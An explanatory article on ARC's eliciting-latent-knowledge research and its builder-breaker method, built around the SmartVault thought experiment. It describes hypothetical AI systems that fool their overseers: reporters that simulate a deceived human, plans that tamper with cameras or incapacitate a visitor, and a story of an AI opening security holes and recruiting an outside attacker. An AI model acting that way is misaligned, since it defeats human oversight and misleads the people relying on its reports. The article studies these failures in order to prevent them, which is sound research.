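# Builder-breaker counterexample games in research on eliciting what AI models know

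## The problem: a model may know things people cannot check

An AI model may use information to make its predictions without ever stating that information in its outputs. Researchers call this latent knowledge. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the AI safety problem of training a model to report what it knows truthfully, including where people cannot check the report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021) gave the problem its name. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that looks for ways to make powerful AI systems act as people intend, and Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The report also uses the problem to demonstrate a research method called the builder-breaker game, in which one side proposes a way to train a model and the other describes a hypothetical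 case in which the training fails.

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour by hand. They choose a score, called the loss, that measures how far the model's outputs are from the wanted ones. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps to reduce the loss. Developers can see the outputs and the loss, but it is much harder for them to tell what the model computes to produce those outputs.

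### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues use an imaginary building, the SmartVault, to explain the problem. The SmartVault protects a diamond from thieves. It has a vast number of sensors and actuators (locks, motors and other parts that a computer can move), and no person knows how to operate them all, so the owner leaves this to an AI system. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes the camera's recording so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. People watch and judge such forecasts, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure goes through many action sequences and selects one whose forecast looks good.

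This arrangement is useful because nobody has to understand the actions themselves, but that also creates a problem. Some action sequences keep the diamond on its pedestal, while others replace it with a fake or interfere with the camera, and the forecast video looks just as good. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account of the report, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond to the front of the lens. The people see a diamond and approve, and their approval steers the system towards similar plans.

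More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors, but they do not want to rely on them because a sufficiently sophisticated plan may defeat any given set. They also think it is dangerous if an owner has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself. A person who walks into the vault to look is another sensor that a plan could defeat. In the case that worries them most, the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report. One could also avoid building systems that select plans nobody understands, but Christiano and colleagues worry that such systems may be so effective that somebody will deploy them anyway.

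The approach they propose to study starts from the predictor. If a plan ends with a photograph over the camera lens, the picture no longer depends on what happens in the room, yet the predictor still forecasts it correctly. It could hardly do so unless its computation somewhere represented the covering of the lens. Gerlach's post *Eliciting latent knowledge* contains the abstract of a talk in which Christiano gives a more everyday example. A video model may infer the positions and velocities of objects, even though nobody asked for them, because it needs them to predict the next frame and so lower its loss.

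In this sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues list informal signs of knowledge but do not define it formally. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably correlates with the known fact, and that this correlation is why the model has a lower loss. Such knowledge does not require awareness or an intention to hide anything, and the facts concern the world outside the model, such as where the diamond is.

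Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, note that the 2021 report does not specify for whom a model's knowledge is latent, and they choose the party who asks the questions. A model can know more than that party because it observes more. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet remained hidden from them until Johann Galle pointed a telescope at it in September 1846. A model can also know more from the same observations. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its laser distance measurements to a human operator. The operator receives every data point but cannot interpret them, while the drone's AI uses them to infer the shapes of the objects around it. Similarly, people can replay the SmartVault's video and read its list of actions, and still fail to work out what those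 actions did.

### A reporter, and two ways it can turn out

If the predictor holds the information, the owner would like to ask for it. A neural network can have several output stages, called heads, that share one body of computation. Astral Codex Ten compares this with a chess program in which one head aims at a win for white and another at a win for black, both using the same understanding of the game. In the SmartVault, one head produces the forecast video. Christiano and colleagues add another, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An evaluator who hears "no" can reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked. In the discussion under ARC's announcement of the report, Cotra stressed that the robber may use technology beyond human comprehension, as long as people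 can understand the outcome, that the diamond is gone.

The reporter also needs training, which requires answers to learn from. Ideally these would be ground truth, meaning correct answers obtained independently of the model under test, but nobody has such answers for tampering that people cannot detect. The obvious first strategy is therefore to train the reporter on easy cases and hope it also answers correctly on hard ones. In the easy cases, a weak AI operates the vault, and any tampering it attempts is clumsy enough that people can label each case with confidence. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that this works, because the predictor already understands the situation and the most natural way to answer questions may be to translate that understanding into human language.

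To see how it might go wrong, they assume a simple form for the predictor's reasoning, a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram whose nodes stand for uncertain facts and whose arrows show which facts depend on which. Each node has a table of its probabilities given the nodes that point to it. Inference means fixing the observed nodes and calculating the probabilities of all the others.

The predictor's net has nodes for the first part of the video, the actions, and the second part of the video. Many other nodes lie between these and may represent anything from the presence of the diamond to the voltage on a particular wire. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, infers the rest, and outputs the second part. The people who label the training cases have their own net, with different nodes. They see both parts of the video and the actions, infer what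 happened, and read the answer off the relevant nodes.

Two very different reporters fit into this picture.

The direct translator converts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. For example, the human net might have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor has a node for every point in space that records what is there. The direct translator searches the predictor's nodes for the diamond and sets the human node to match.

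The human simulator does not use those conclusions. It predicts, from the videos and the actions alone, what a person who saw them would believe.

Let *v₁* and *v₂* be the two parts of the video, *a* the actions, *z* the remaining nodes of the predictor's net and *h* the nodes of the human net. The direct translator computes *h* = *f*(*z*), where *f* is the translation. The human simulator computes *P*(*h* | *v₁*, *a*, *v₂*) using the human net's probabilities. The labellers did the same when they produced the training answers, so the human simulator is a more accurate description of where the labels come from than the direct translator is.

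| What happens | What the camera shows | A person's answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doors lock and the thief gives up | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief walks out with the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| The thief tapes a photograph crookedly over the lens | An obvious photograph | No | No | No |
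| The thief leaves a fake that nobody can tell from the original | A diamond | Yes, wrongly | No | Yes |

The reporters give the same answers where people judge correctly and different answers where something fools people. A training set of easy questions should contain only cases like the first three rows. If a case like the last row is included by mistake with its human label, the human simulator gets a lower loss than the direct translator because it copies the human error. Christiano and colleagues set such errors aside and assume perfect labels, since they see several promising ways to reduce or tolerate errors. Even with perfect labels, both reporters have exactly the same loss, and it is not obvious which of them gradient descent would find.

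The same problem can arise in settings without diamonds or cameras. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" because the judge the model imitates need not be a person.

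At this stage, it is unclear how likely training is to produce a human simulator. If it does, then when the owner asks whether the diamond is safe, the reporter will answer as a deceived onlooker would, and the search will again favour plans that fool the camera.

### When the model's concepts are not ours

So far the translation *f* has been simple, but it may not be. An ontology mismatch is a difference between the concepts a model uses to represent the world and the concepts people use. When ARC announced the report, it named the mapping between the two as the core difficulty.

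Christiano and colleagues work through a small, exact example using the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules about their neighbours. In their version, the predictor reasons about individual cells. The imagined humans see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. Each object is a precise pattern of cells. To answer whether an object is at a certain place at a certain time, the direct translator adds up the probability of all cell histories in which that pattern appears there at that time. The human simulator reduces the histories to block counts and reasons from the counts as the humans would.

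The example is useful because the correct translation exists and can be written down. The authors expect mismatches in large AI models to be less orderly. They consider the textbook mismatch, in which a model thinks in atoms and people think in solid objects, a helpful mental picture but not very likely. A model might also predict society using principles that never mention individual beliefs or preferences. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which a model's internal structures correspond to nothing a person would recognise as a concept. Friedl and colleagues exclude the issue by assuming that the model and the world have the same set of variables, and they concede that without this assumption even defining an honest answer may be difficult.

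### Worst case and average case

No real model reasons with a single tidy Bayes net, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. They expect shortcuts, correlations and several kinds of reasoning side by side. They keep the assumption because such a predictor is logically consistent and physically possible, and they count a training method as a failure if it fails on any such predictor, however rare. They also doubt that a messier predictor would make an honest reporter easier to train, though this is more a judgement than an argument.

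The standard is the worst case, meaning the least favourable situation that is still plausible, however unlikely. Most machine learning research instead reports the average case, which is performance averaged over examples from a stated distribution. The difference matters for the SmartVault because the system searches for plans that look good. A reporter that errs on only one plan in a million has an excellent average, but that plan may look good enough for the system to choose it.

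People who discuss AI safety often assume that things go as badly as possible, and they do so for different reasons. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns that they often conflate these reasons and reason badly as a result. Christiano and colleagues make the assumption partly because they fear that a method that works for AI at human level may fail soon afterwards, for example because it relied on the system being unable to outsmart people, leaving too little time to develop another. The assumption also simplifies research. Christiano explains in *My research methodology* that a method that has to work in every case has to work in toy cases too, so a researcher can spend much of the time on those without knowing what future AI will look like.

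A solution must also be what researchers call competitive. The report compares the builder's model with the same model trained without any safety measure. The builder may change the architecture and the training, but the new model must perform about as well at the original task, run in similar time and need only a little more computation to train. Above all, when somebody asks the model a question, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another.

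### Why the authors worked on paper

Many machine learning researchers had told Christiano and his colleagues that they were sceptical of theoretical work on AI safety because it lacks good feedback and has only a tenuous connection to real risks. Christiano and his colleagues shared many of these concerns but still saw a place for theory alongside experiments. Researchers can examine many training strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement and test one. Requiring a method that always works also narrows the search, provided that such a method exists. Christiano put the chance of that at perhaps 50%.

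Their remaining reason was that models in 2021 were, they wrote, too weak for experiments on problems of this kind. The direct translator and the human simulator differ only where a model has worked out something that its evaluators cannot, and there are few such cases when the model understands less than its evaluators do. Waiting for stronger models seemed risky, because they feared that little time might pass between when experiments become straightforward and when people urgently need the answer.

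## How a round is played and who wins it

Theoretical work needs an agreed way to tell when a proposal has failed. Christiano described his own in *My research methodology*, published in March 2021, nine months before the ELK report. He alternates between thinking of a training algorithm that might make an AI model safe and looking for a plausible story in which the algorithm goes wrong. The failure he looks for is a model that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues gave the first task to a builder and the second to a breaker. They also narrowed the failure to a reporter that answers falsely although the model knows the true answer.

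*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a later essay on the method, treats the game as cooperative because both players want a plan that works, and each is responsible for avoiding a different kind of error. One researcher can also play both parts, as Christiano does.

### The five steps

The baseline strategy for the SmartVault, which is to train the reporter on easy cases and hope it answers hard ones correctly, gives a complete example of a round.

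1. The builder proposes a training strategy. Here it is to train the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail. Here the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, but with different ones.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in this test case, which is the direct translator.
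4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead, which is the human simulator.
5. The builder may argue that the scenario is implausible. The builder can ask for more details and look for a contradiction among them, or argue that training would find the desired reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument in step 5, play returns to step 2 and the breaker looks for another test case. If the breaker wins, play returns to step 1 and the builder needs a new strategy. In practice, the players often go back to step 3 first, where the builder revises the desired reporter, perhaps using an idea from the breaker's bad reporter, and the breaker responds. They move on to a new test case or strategy only after this exchange has settled.

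In step 3, the builder only has to say what an honest reporter would do in the case at hand, and the breaker can choose cases where this is clear. The builder does not need a general rule for translating a predictor's concepts into human ones. Christiano and colleagues have no such rule, and they cannot say precisely why such a translation should exist.

Step 5 involves most of the judgement. The builder cannot dismiss a test case as unlikely, because the standard is the worst case, but can object that a simplification has removed something important. For instance, if a Bayes net leaves out some property of how people learn, the builder may demand a test case that includes it. The breaker's choices are limited too. A reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana", would also fit any training data from before 2022. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside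 because they expect ordinary regularisation (techniques that discourage needlessly complicated models) to prevent them.

Between these limits, the builder bears the burden of proof. In the comments under *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is compelling enough to make him look for a new algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it is not, which he called a low bar. Other researchers dispute where that bar should be.

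### The baseline round with invented numbers

A hypothetical example shows why the breaker wins the baseline round. Suppose the owner of the SmartVault collects 10,000 clips in which a weak AI operates the vault. For each clip, people watch the video, read the list of actions and correctly say whether the diamond is still there. Both reporters match all 10,000 labels, so the data do not push gradient descent toward either one.

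Now suppose the watchers were wrong about 20 of the clips because the weak AI happened to swap the diamond so neatly that everybody missed it. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and training counts all 20 answers as errors. The human simulator repeats the watchers' mistakes and keeps its perfect score. The human simulator can predict only mistakes that follow from what the watchers saw, not random ones such as pressing the wrong key.

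Finally, the strong AI takes over and its search produces 100 plans with tampering that no person can detect. In each plan, the diamond is gone but the video shows it on its pedestal.

| Invented data | Errors of the direct translator | Errors of the human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 training clips, all with correct labels | 0 | 0 |
| The same clips, 20 of them with wrong labels | 20 | 0 |
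| 100 later plans with undetectable tampering, compared with what really happened | 0 | 100 |

The owner could calculate the first two rows but not the third, since nobody who watches the vault has the correct answers for those 100 plans. The breaker has them only because the breaker wrote the scenario.

The breaker only has to show that gradient descent could find the human simulator, not that it would. To win, the builder would need an argument that training favours the direct translator, and there is no basis for one when both reporters have the same loss.

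The 20 wrong labels would be a serious problem on their own. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if an honest reporter needs only 10,000 examples to learn from, training can tolerate only an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The invented rate is 20 times that limit. They suggest penalising only answers that a person confidently judges to be worse than some alternative, using a second AI to point out ways the labeller might be mistaken, or finding the few examples that influence the reporter most and then checking or discarding them. At best, these remedies turn the second row of the table into the first, where the two reporters are still tied.

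### What the breaker has to show

Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a win for the breaker only if the breaker also argues that the question has a clear answer, that the model understood the question, and that it knew the answer.

The model must understand the question, which it does if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.

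The model's answer must also be unambiguously wrong. This usually requires a question about something concrete that people easily understand, and a typical situation. If a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with it, that is a typical robbery. But if somebody replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with other carbon atoms over many years, the right answer is unclear, and the breaker should choose another case.

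Finally, the model must know that its answer is wrong. The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts an event's visible consequences while its reporter denies that the event happened.

The convincing fake meets all three conditions. The predictor predicts a picture of a diamond because the plan puts a fake on the pedestal, so it very likely represents that the real diamond is gone. If it can also predict what people say about diamonds and about things being "still in the room", it should be able to answer the owner's question.

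Christiano and colleagues use some stranger cases to show when the breaker can win. In one, people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes influenza, while the AI knows about viruses. The breaker could not win by asking whether miasma was present at a party, because the people's idea of miasma is too vague to make an answer clearly wrong. In another, the AI represents the world as constantly changing fields and has no concept of a lasting object. Somebody removes a chair at 7:05 and puts an identical one in its place. The breaker could win if the reporter then says that the same chair has stood there all along and that nothing has happened to it, because that answer is clearly wrong even though the AI does not think in terms of chairs.

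An appendix contains a longer list of criteria for knowledge. The criteria concern a model *M* that, given an input *x*, answers a question *Q* with *A*, although another answer *A′* is better. *Z* is the fact that *Q* is about. In the fake diamond example, *Z* is whether the real diamond is in the room, *A* is "yes" and *A′* is "no".

Several of the criteria concern the question and its language. *Q* must be clearly about *Z*, both on this input and in all relevant training examples. *A* and *A′* must be very different. If they are estimates of a quantity, the gap between them should be large compared with the uncertainty about that quantity. *Z* must have observable effects that people roughly understand. *M* must have learned how people use the relevant words, including when they discuss hypothetical cases. It must also answer *Q* correctly when people can work out *Z* themselves and a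 correct answer lowers the loss.

The remaining conditions concern the model's computation. *Z* has to matter for the original task, so that the best output would change if *Z* were different. The sign of knowledge mentioned earlier, a feature of the computation that reliably correlates with *Z* and so lowers the loss, also has to make a difference on the input *x* itself. On *x*, *M*'s output should have a significantly lower loss in the real world, where *A′* is right, than in a world where *A* was the better answer. For example, the fake might reflect light slightly differently from the diamond, in a way people overlook. If the predictor's forecast includes that reflection, the forecast is more accurate with the fake on the pedestal than it would be with the real diamond there.

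Christiano and colleagues do not offer this list as a definition. A model might know something without meeting every criterion. A breaker might also construct a case that meets them all but in which, intuitively, the model did not really know better, and the builder could then try to argue this. The researchers do not expect a formal definition until somebody has solved the problem, so until then people have to use their judgement. They admit that this is unsatisfying, but all the strategies they had examined failed in cases where nobody would seriously doubt what the model knew. They expect research to have made significant progress by the time players have to argue about whether a model knows something.

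### The cost of a strategy

A builder can also lose because a strategy adds too much overhead, even if the reporter never gives a false answer. Christiano and colleagues measure this overhead against a model without safety measures, which they call the unaligned benchmark. It consists of an architecture *M*<sub>θ</sub> with parameters *θ*, a loss function *ℒ*, and an optimisation algorithm that chooses *θ* to make *ℒ* small.

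The builder supplies a modified architecture *M*<sub>θ</sub>⁺ that takes the same inputs and gives the same outputs, but can then also answer a question in ordinary language. The builder also supplies a training procedure, which may use a different loss from the start or may first train the benchmark and then adjust it. The new model has to stay close to the benchmark in performance, running time and training compute. Ideally, the extra training compute would also grow more slowly than the compute used for the benchmark. If a developer used ten times as much compute on the benchmark, the extra compute needed for honest answers would then rise by less than a factor of ten.

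Without the competitiveness condition, the builder could win by restricting the SmartVault to plans that people can follow, but owners would still have a reason to switch to a more effective system. *My research methodology* makes this point in economic terms. People who distrust an AI's model of the world can decline to use it, but then they cannot compete with those who do. The condition is meant to remove the incentive to take the risk of using an AI that people distrust. Some of the later strategies fail because they do not meet it.

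### Testing the counterexample

Players rarely write out a strategy or a counterexample in full. The builder usually starts with a general idea, such as labelling only the cases people are sure about, and the breaker tries to defeat every strategy that could come from it. If this is difficult, the builder adds details, which makes the breaker's job easier. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician leaving a proof informal because it could be formalized if needed. Failing to make a vague counterexample more precise is a sign that the players trusted their intuitions too far.

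Christiano acknowledges in *My research methodology* that the breaker's story cannot be completely precise. A computer scientist who suspects that an algorithm runs slowly on some kind of graph can, if necessary, write down every point and line of the graph. Too much happens in a story about the world for anyone to do the same, but the breaker can keep adding details and see whether the story still makes sense. If the story is that an AI deceives people by hacking their cameras, the breaker might specify that it changes some configuration files in ways that create security holes nobody understands, and then sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker.

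Christiano gives an example of a story that failed this test in its original form. It was directed against imitative generalisation, a proposal for finding a model of the world that people can understand. Ordinary training searches for any model that predicts the data, in this case videos. Imitative generalisation searches for a model that people find plausible and can use to predict the videos themselves. The hope is that such a model would also help them recognise when somebody has hacked the camera.

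In the story, the AI learns physics at the level of atoms and predicts everything else, including human behaviour, by simulating them. The videos are data on a computer that is itself part of the simulated world, so the AI can read the data directly off the simulated machine. It never has to learn which arrangements of atoms are people or diamonds.

This would defeat the search for an understandable model. Let *m* be the facts about atoms and *f* a further fact that connects atoms with familiar objects. A simple version of the search looks for a high value of

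log *P*(*m*) + log *P*(videos | *m*),

where *P*(*m*) measures how plausible people find *m*. Adding *f* does not increase the second term, because *m* already contains everything that helps to predict the videos. It can only reduce the first term, because *m* and *f* together cannot be more probable than *m* alone. The search therefore has no reason to include *f*, which is exactly what people need if they want to ask about the diamond.

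When Christiano looked more closely, he found the story inconsistent because a computer cannot run a detailed physical simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. Under the rules of the later game, the builder would then have won step 5.

But Christiano found a way to repair the story. In the repaired version, the AI has to treat some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way. Its concepts can still be lower-level than human ones, or they can be simple but alien, which he thought more realistic. In either case, the AI can predict the videos without the fact *f*, so the search still leaves *f* out. The failure did not depend on the detail that was inconsistent. To rule out a counterexample for good, a builder has to find an objection that also applies to its repaired versions. Christiano accepted that further work might reveal other contradictions, but he thought something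 like this could probably happen, and he went back to improving or replacing imitative generalisation.

### Two ways to succeed

*My research methodology* describes two outcomes that would count as success. One is a precise algorithm for which nobody can tell a plausible failure story. Christiano put the chance of finding one at 25–50%. If one were found, he would want to implement it and test it in practice. He expected at best convincing arguments and some years of unsuccessful attempts to find a failure, not a proof of safety, and experiments could still reveal unforeseen problems.

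The other outcome is a hard case that seems to defeat every algorithm. When all the algorithms Christiano knows seem bound to fail, he first uses their failure stories as a guide to a new one. If he has no new ideas, he checks the stories again for contradictions. If a story conflicts with something he is prepared to assume about the world, he states the assumption explicitly and discards the stories that violate it. If the remaining stories are still plausible, he tries to combine them into a general explanation of why the problem might be impossible to solve. For ELK, the hard case would be a test case that defeats every strategy the researchers can think of and makes them doubt that a solution should exist.

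Between these two outcomes, the type of objection is a rough sign of progress. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* distinguishes an early game, in which plans and objections are informal, from a late game, in which both are formal. A good early objection rules out many similar plans at once. If the breaker can find only a small technical fault, that suggests the plan is plausible on its own terms and worth developing further.

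In its short description of the method, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says the main drawback is that researchers who reject every algorithm with a plausible failure story may completely miss strategies that work because of some important structure in realistic models. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a 2024 overview, still describes the organisation's approach as "builder-breaker". According to the overview, ARC makes worst-case assumptions only about questions that depend on unknown facts, such as how advanced AI systems generalise, and uses experiments mostly to generate and probe theoretical ideas.

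By December 2021, neither side had won the game for ELK. Every strategy Christiano and colleagues had examined failed in some test case, but they did not think anyone had yet found a counterexample that cleanly captured a fundamental difficulty.

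## Eight strategies and their counterexamples in the 2021 report

In the baseline round, training on easy questions could produce either reporter. Christiano and colleagues then play eight more rounds, each testing a new strategy. The first three strategies add correctly labeled training cases that would fool an onlooker, to keep the human simulator from getting a perfect score. The other five add a training penalty that targets how the human simulator works rather than what it answers.

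### An operator who labels their own tricks

In the first strategy, a trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool colleagues who are watching. The operator then supplies the labels, because the operator knows what the plan was for.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and builds a plan around one of them. An observer with the same video and list of actions thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer therefore answers a training question incorrectly, while the direct translator answers it correctly as long as the predictor noticed the trick.

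The breaker responds with a more thorough human simulator. Christiano and colleagues assume that the operator and the observer share one Bayes net, so the observer could follow the plan if the operator explained it. A reporter could therefore simulate an observer who checks all 100 weaknesses and finds the tampering at number 9. Simulating such a thorough observer takes too much computation in general. For example, if the operator wrote a text and encrypted it, the time needed to decrypt it would grow exponentially. The breaker therefore settles for a reporter that does the best inference it can in the human net. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the video will look normal, it must have detected the weakness, and a reporter of similar ability should detect it too. The bad reporter then fails only on tricks that the predictor also misses, and the direct translator fails on the same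 ones.

The two reporters later give different answers if the predictor understands something that the human net cannot represent. In the report's example, the strong AI knows a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt a computer's memory under harmless-looking conditions, and it uses this fact to attack the camera. Even perfect inference in the human net would not reveal the attack. Such a gap in understanding is a reasonable assumption, since the owner uses the AI precisely because it understands the vault better than people do.

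The bad reporter predicts how a human operator would label the case. No human operator could have designed this attack, so the reporter has to assume one who stumbled on it by accident and noticed nothing. This story may seem to make little sense, and Christiano and colleagues agree that it is not the most likely explanation of the data. They still consider it a plausible way for a model to generalise, because the model never encountered anything so improbable in training. The most likely explanation might be worse, for example that somebody has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI now makes the decisions.

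### AI assistants that extend human understanding

In the second strategy, the builder tries to teach operators who do not know enough, using AI assistants to help them learn faster. People learn about the world by reading, arguing and running experiments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". An operator who has learned about the transistors can devise tricks that involve them and label those tricks correctly, while a reporter limited to the original human net will get them wrong.

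The assistants might be untrustworthy. Several proposals address this, including debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. Loosely, they train AI systems only on tasks that people can divide into smaller and smaller parts until a person can judge each part directly. Christiano had spent some time looking for obstacles to such proposals, but for this round he and his co-authors assume that the proposals work and that the assistants honestly explain what they find, as well as their abilities and time allow.

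The breaker replies that gradient descent and human learning may not take the same amount of computation to reach the same knowledge. Gradient descent changes a model in whatever way improves its predictions, while people change their beliefs in steps they can understand. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. The second could easily take much more computation to train.

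A solution has to be competitive, so the assistants may use only a little more computation than it took to train the original system. If science takes more computation than training, the assistants will reach that limit before people understand everything the predictor understands. The bad reporter does its best inference in the best human-understandable net that can be built within the limit. (Christiano and colleagues still call this a human simulator.) All its training answers look correct to the people and their assistants.

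This test case needs a predictor with knowledge that gradient descent finds easily but that explanation uncovers only with great effort. The authors call the case at least superficially plausible. A builder could try to show that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. But the breaker can simply answer "no" whenever the builder asks whether people could learn some fact by some method, and the builder would have to find a contradiction in those answers to win this way. The breaker wins this round mainly because the builder bears the burden of proof.

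### Imitative generalisation

If gradient descent learns more efficiently than people do, people might use it to improve their understanding of the world. Imitative generalisation aims to do this by searching for a model of the world that people find plausible and can use themselves. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, an explanation that grew out of work with Christiano at OpenAI, uses photographs of dogs to illustrate the method.

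Suppose somebody trains a dog breed classifier on labelled photographs in which every husky stands on snow, but needs it to work on unlabelled photographs in which some huskies stand on grass. Two rules fit the labelled photographs equally well: a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or a picture shows a husky if its lower half is mostly white. A neural network may well learn the second rule, though a person would find the first far more plausible, even without knowing the names of the breeds.

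Let *z* be a set of written instructions for labelling photographs, and let the labelled set consist of photographs *x*<sub>i</sub> with labels *y*<sub>i</sub>.

1. People judge how plausible various instructions are, and how probable a label is for a given photograph if the instructions are right. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement.
2. A search looks for the instructions *z\** that maximise log *P*<sub>H</sub>(*z*) + Σ<sub>i</sub> log *P*<sub>H</sub>(*y*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>i</sub>, *z*), where *P*<sub>H</sub> stands for the human judgements.
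3. People follow *z\** to label photographs from the second set, and a final model learns to imitate those labels.

The sum over the labelled photographs is the same for both rules about huskies, so the first term determines the choice, which is the wolf-like dog. The final model trains on the kind of photograph it will classify, including huskies on grass. It never has to extrapolate from snow to grass, because people did that using *z\**.

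In the SmartVault, *z* is a change to the human Bayes net, and the data are the videos that the new net has to predict. The search may use as much computation as training the original predictor would have. A person with AI assistants then adopts the resulting net, operates the vault and labels the results. If all goes well, gradient descent finds the human operator's knowledge with no more computation than it would have needed to find the predictor's, and the computation gap from the previous round disappears.

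The form of *z* is the difficult part in practice. Written instructions for everything a vision model knows would be extremely long, and it is unclear how much text could convey about something like protein folding. Another option is a neural network with notes on what its parts detect, but the notes have to be true. If the search labels a snow detector "husky detector", the network still fits the labelled photographs, so people would have to notice that ears, tail and coat don't affect the result and reject the note as implausible. The explanation calls the whole scheme "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". Christiano and colleagues again assume that someone has solved these technical problems.

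The report's counterexample is ontology mismatch. The builder hopes that the search will add facts about transistors and leave familiar nodes such as "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In the worst case, the net that predicts the videos best has no such nodes. It might also keep the names but change their meanings, which is worse if nobody notices. A person who adopts this net can forecast every video but cannot say where the diamond is, and so cannot label anything except the observations. Christiano had run into the same difficulty in *My research methodology*, where nothing made the search include the fact that connects atoms with diamonds.

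Christiano and colleagues do not conclude that the problem is insoluble. People who could not discover such a net within the budget might still be able to understand it once they have it. They imagine aliens who simulate our universe giving us the program, a computer to run it on, and a way to watch ourselves in the result. Discovering the rules of the simulation might have taken humanity tens of thousands of years, but finding which parts of the program correspond to ordinary life might take only a few years, and the right correspondence might be obvious once somebody found it.

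They are not satisfied with this hope because they cannot describe how people would recognise the right correspondence for any net the breaker might propose. If the owner just searches for a reporter that gives good answers on the new net, the search may find a human simulator again. They call finding the correspondence "ontology identification", and they do not know whether it makes up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. Much of the rest may lie in predictors that themselves learn or plan while they compute a forecast. They conclude that better data will not be enough on its own and that something else has to make training favour the direct translator.

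### A penalty on complexity

The remaining strategies change what training minimises. In addition to the loss for wrong answers, the reporter pays a penalty:

total loss = answer loss + *λ* × penalty,

where *λ* is a positive number that sets the penalty's weight. As the authors assume perfect labels, both reporters have the same answer loss, and training should favour whichever has the smaller penalty. The builder needs a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

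The first candidate is complexity, which one could measure by the size of the reporter's parameters. A human simulator has to contain a complete model of how people think about the world, while the direct translator needs only instructions for finding each human concept in the predictor's net. If one trains a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is, the direct translator needs instructions for only a few concepts, but the human simulator still needs the complete human model. A trustworthy narrow reporter would also help train a general one, which would have to agree with it.

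In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (June 2021), Christiano defined this human model by how probable people find each possible history of the world and what each history would look like on camera. The complexity penalty works if the translation is shorter to write down than these two parts combined.

The breaker can make the translation as complicated as the test case requires, because the direct translator's complexity depends on the distance between the human net and the predictor's, which has no obvious upper bound. The human simulator's complexity depends only on the human net. Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that has to output the number of people in a room, using a predictor that models physics. The translation is fairly short if the predictor represents the room as rigid bodies, longer if it uses molecules, longer again for atoms, and longer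 still for fields.

The Game of Life gives a more exact version. The direct translator must store the full pattern of cells for each object that people recognise, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator stores only how the objects behave, and this description grows more slowly. If the objects consist of enough cells, the human simulator is the simpler reporter.

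The 2021 report concedes that the physics example is not very realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. But it says the inner workings of existing deep learning models already look complicated enough to make a complicated translation plausible. Christiano was less sure in June 2021, when he wrote that his whole argument felt "kind of shaky" and that simple approaches might defeat it even if it was technically correct.

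### A penalty on computation time

The next strategy penalises the time a reporter takes, because a human simulator has to work through the human net to answer even one simple question, while the direct translator might only need to look up the answer in the predictor's results. At first the breaker can reuse the previous counterexample, because looking something up in an enormous predictor also takes time.

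As an invented example, suppose the human simulator takes 2 million steps per question, regardless of the predictor's size, because it works only in the human net. Suppose the direct translator reads one in every 10,000 of the predictor's nodes, at one step per node. If the predictor has *N* nodes, the direct translator takes *N*/10,000 steps, so the two reporters take the same number of steps when *N* is 20 billion.

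| Nodes in the predictor (invented) | Steps for the direct translator | Steps for the human simulator | Reporter with the lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10,000 | 2 million | Direct translator |
| 10 billion | 1 million | 2 million | Direct translator |
| 20 billion | 2 million | 2 million | Neither |
| 100 billion | 10 million | 2 million | Human simulator |
| 10 trillion | 1 billion | 2 million | Human simulator |

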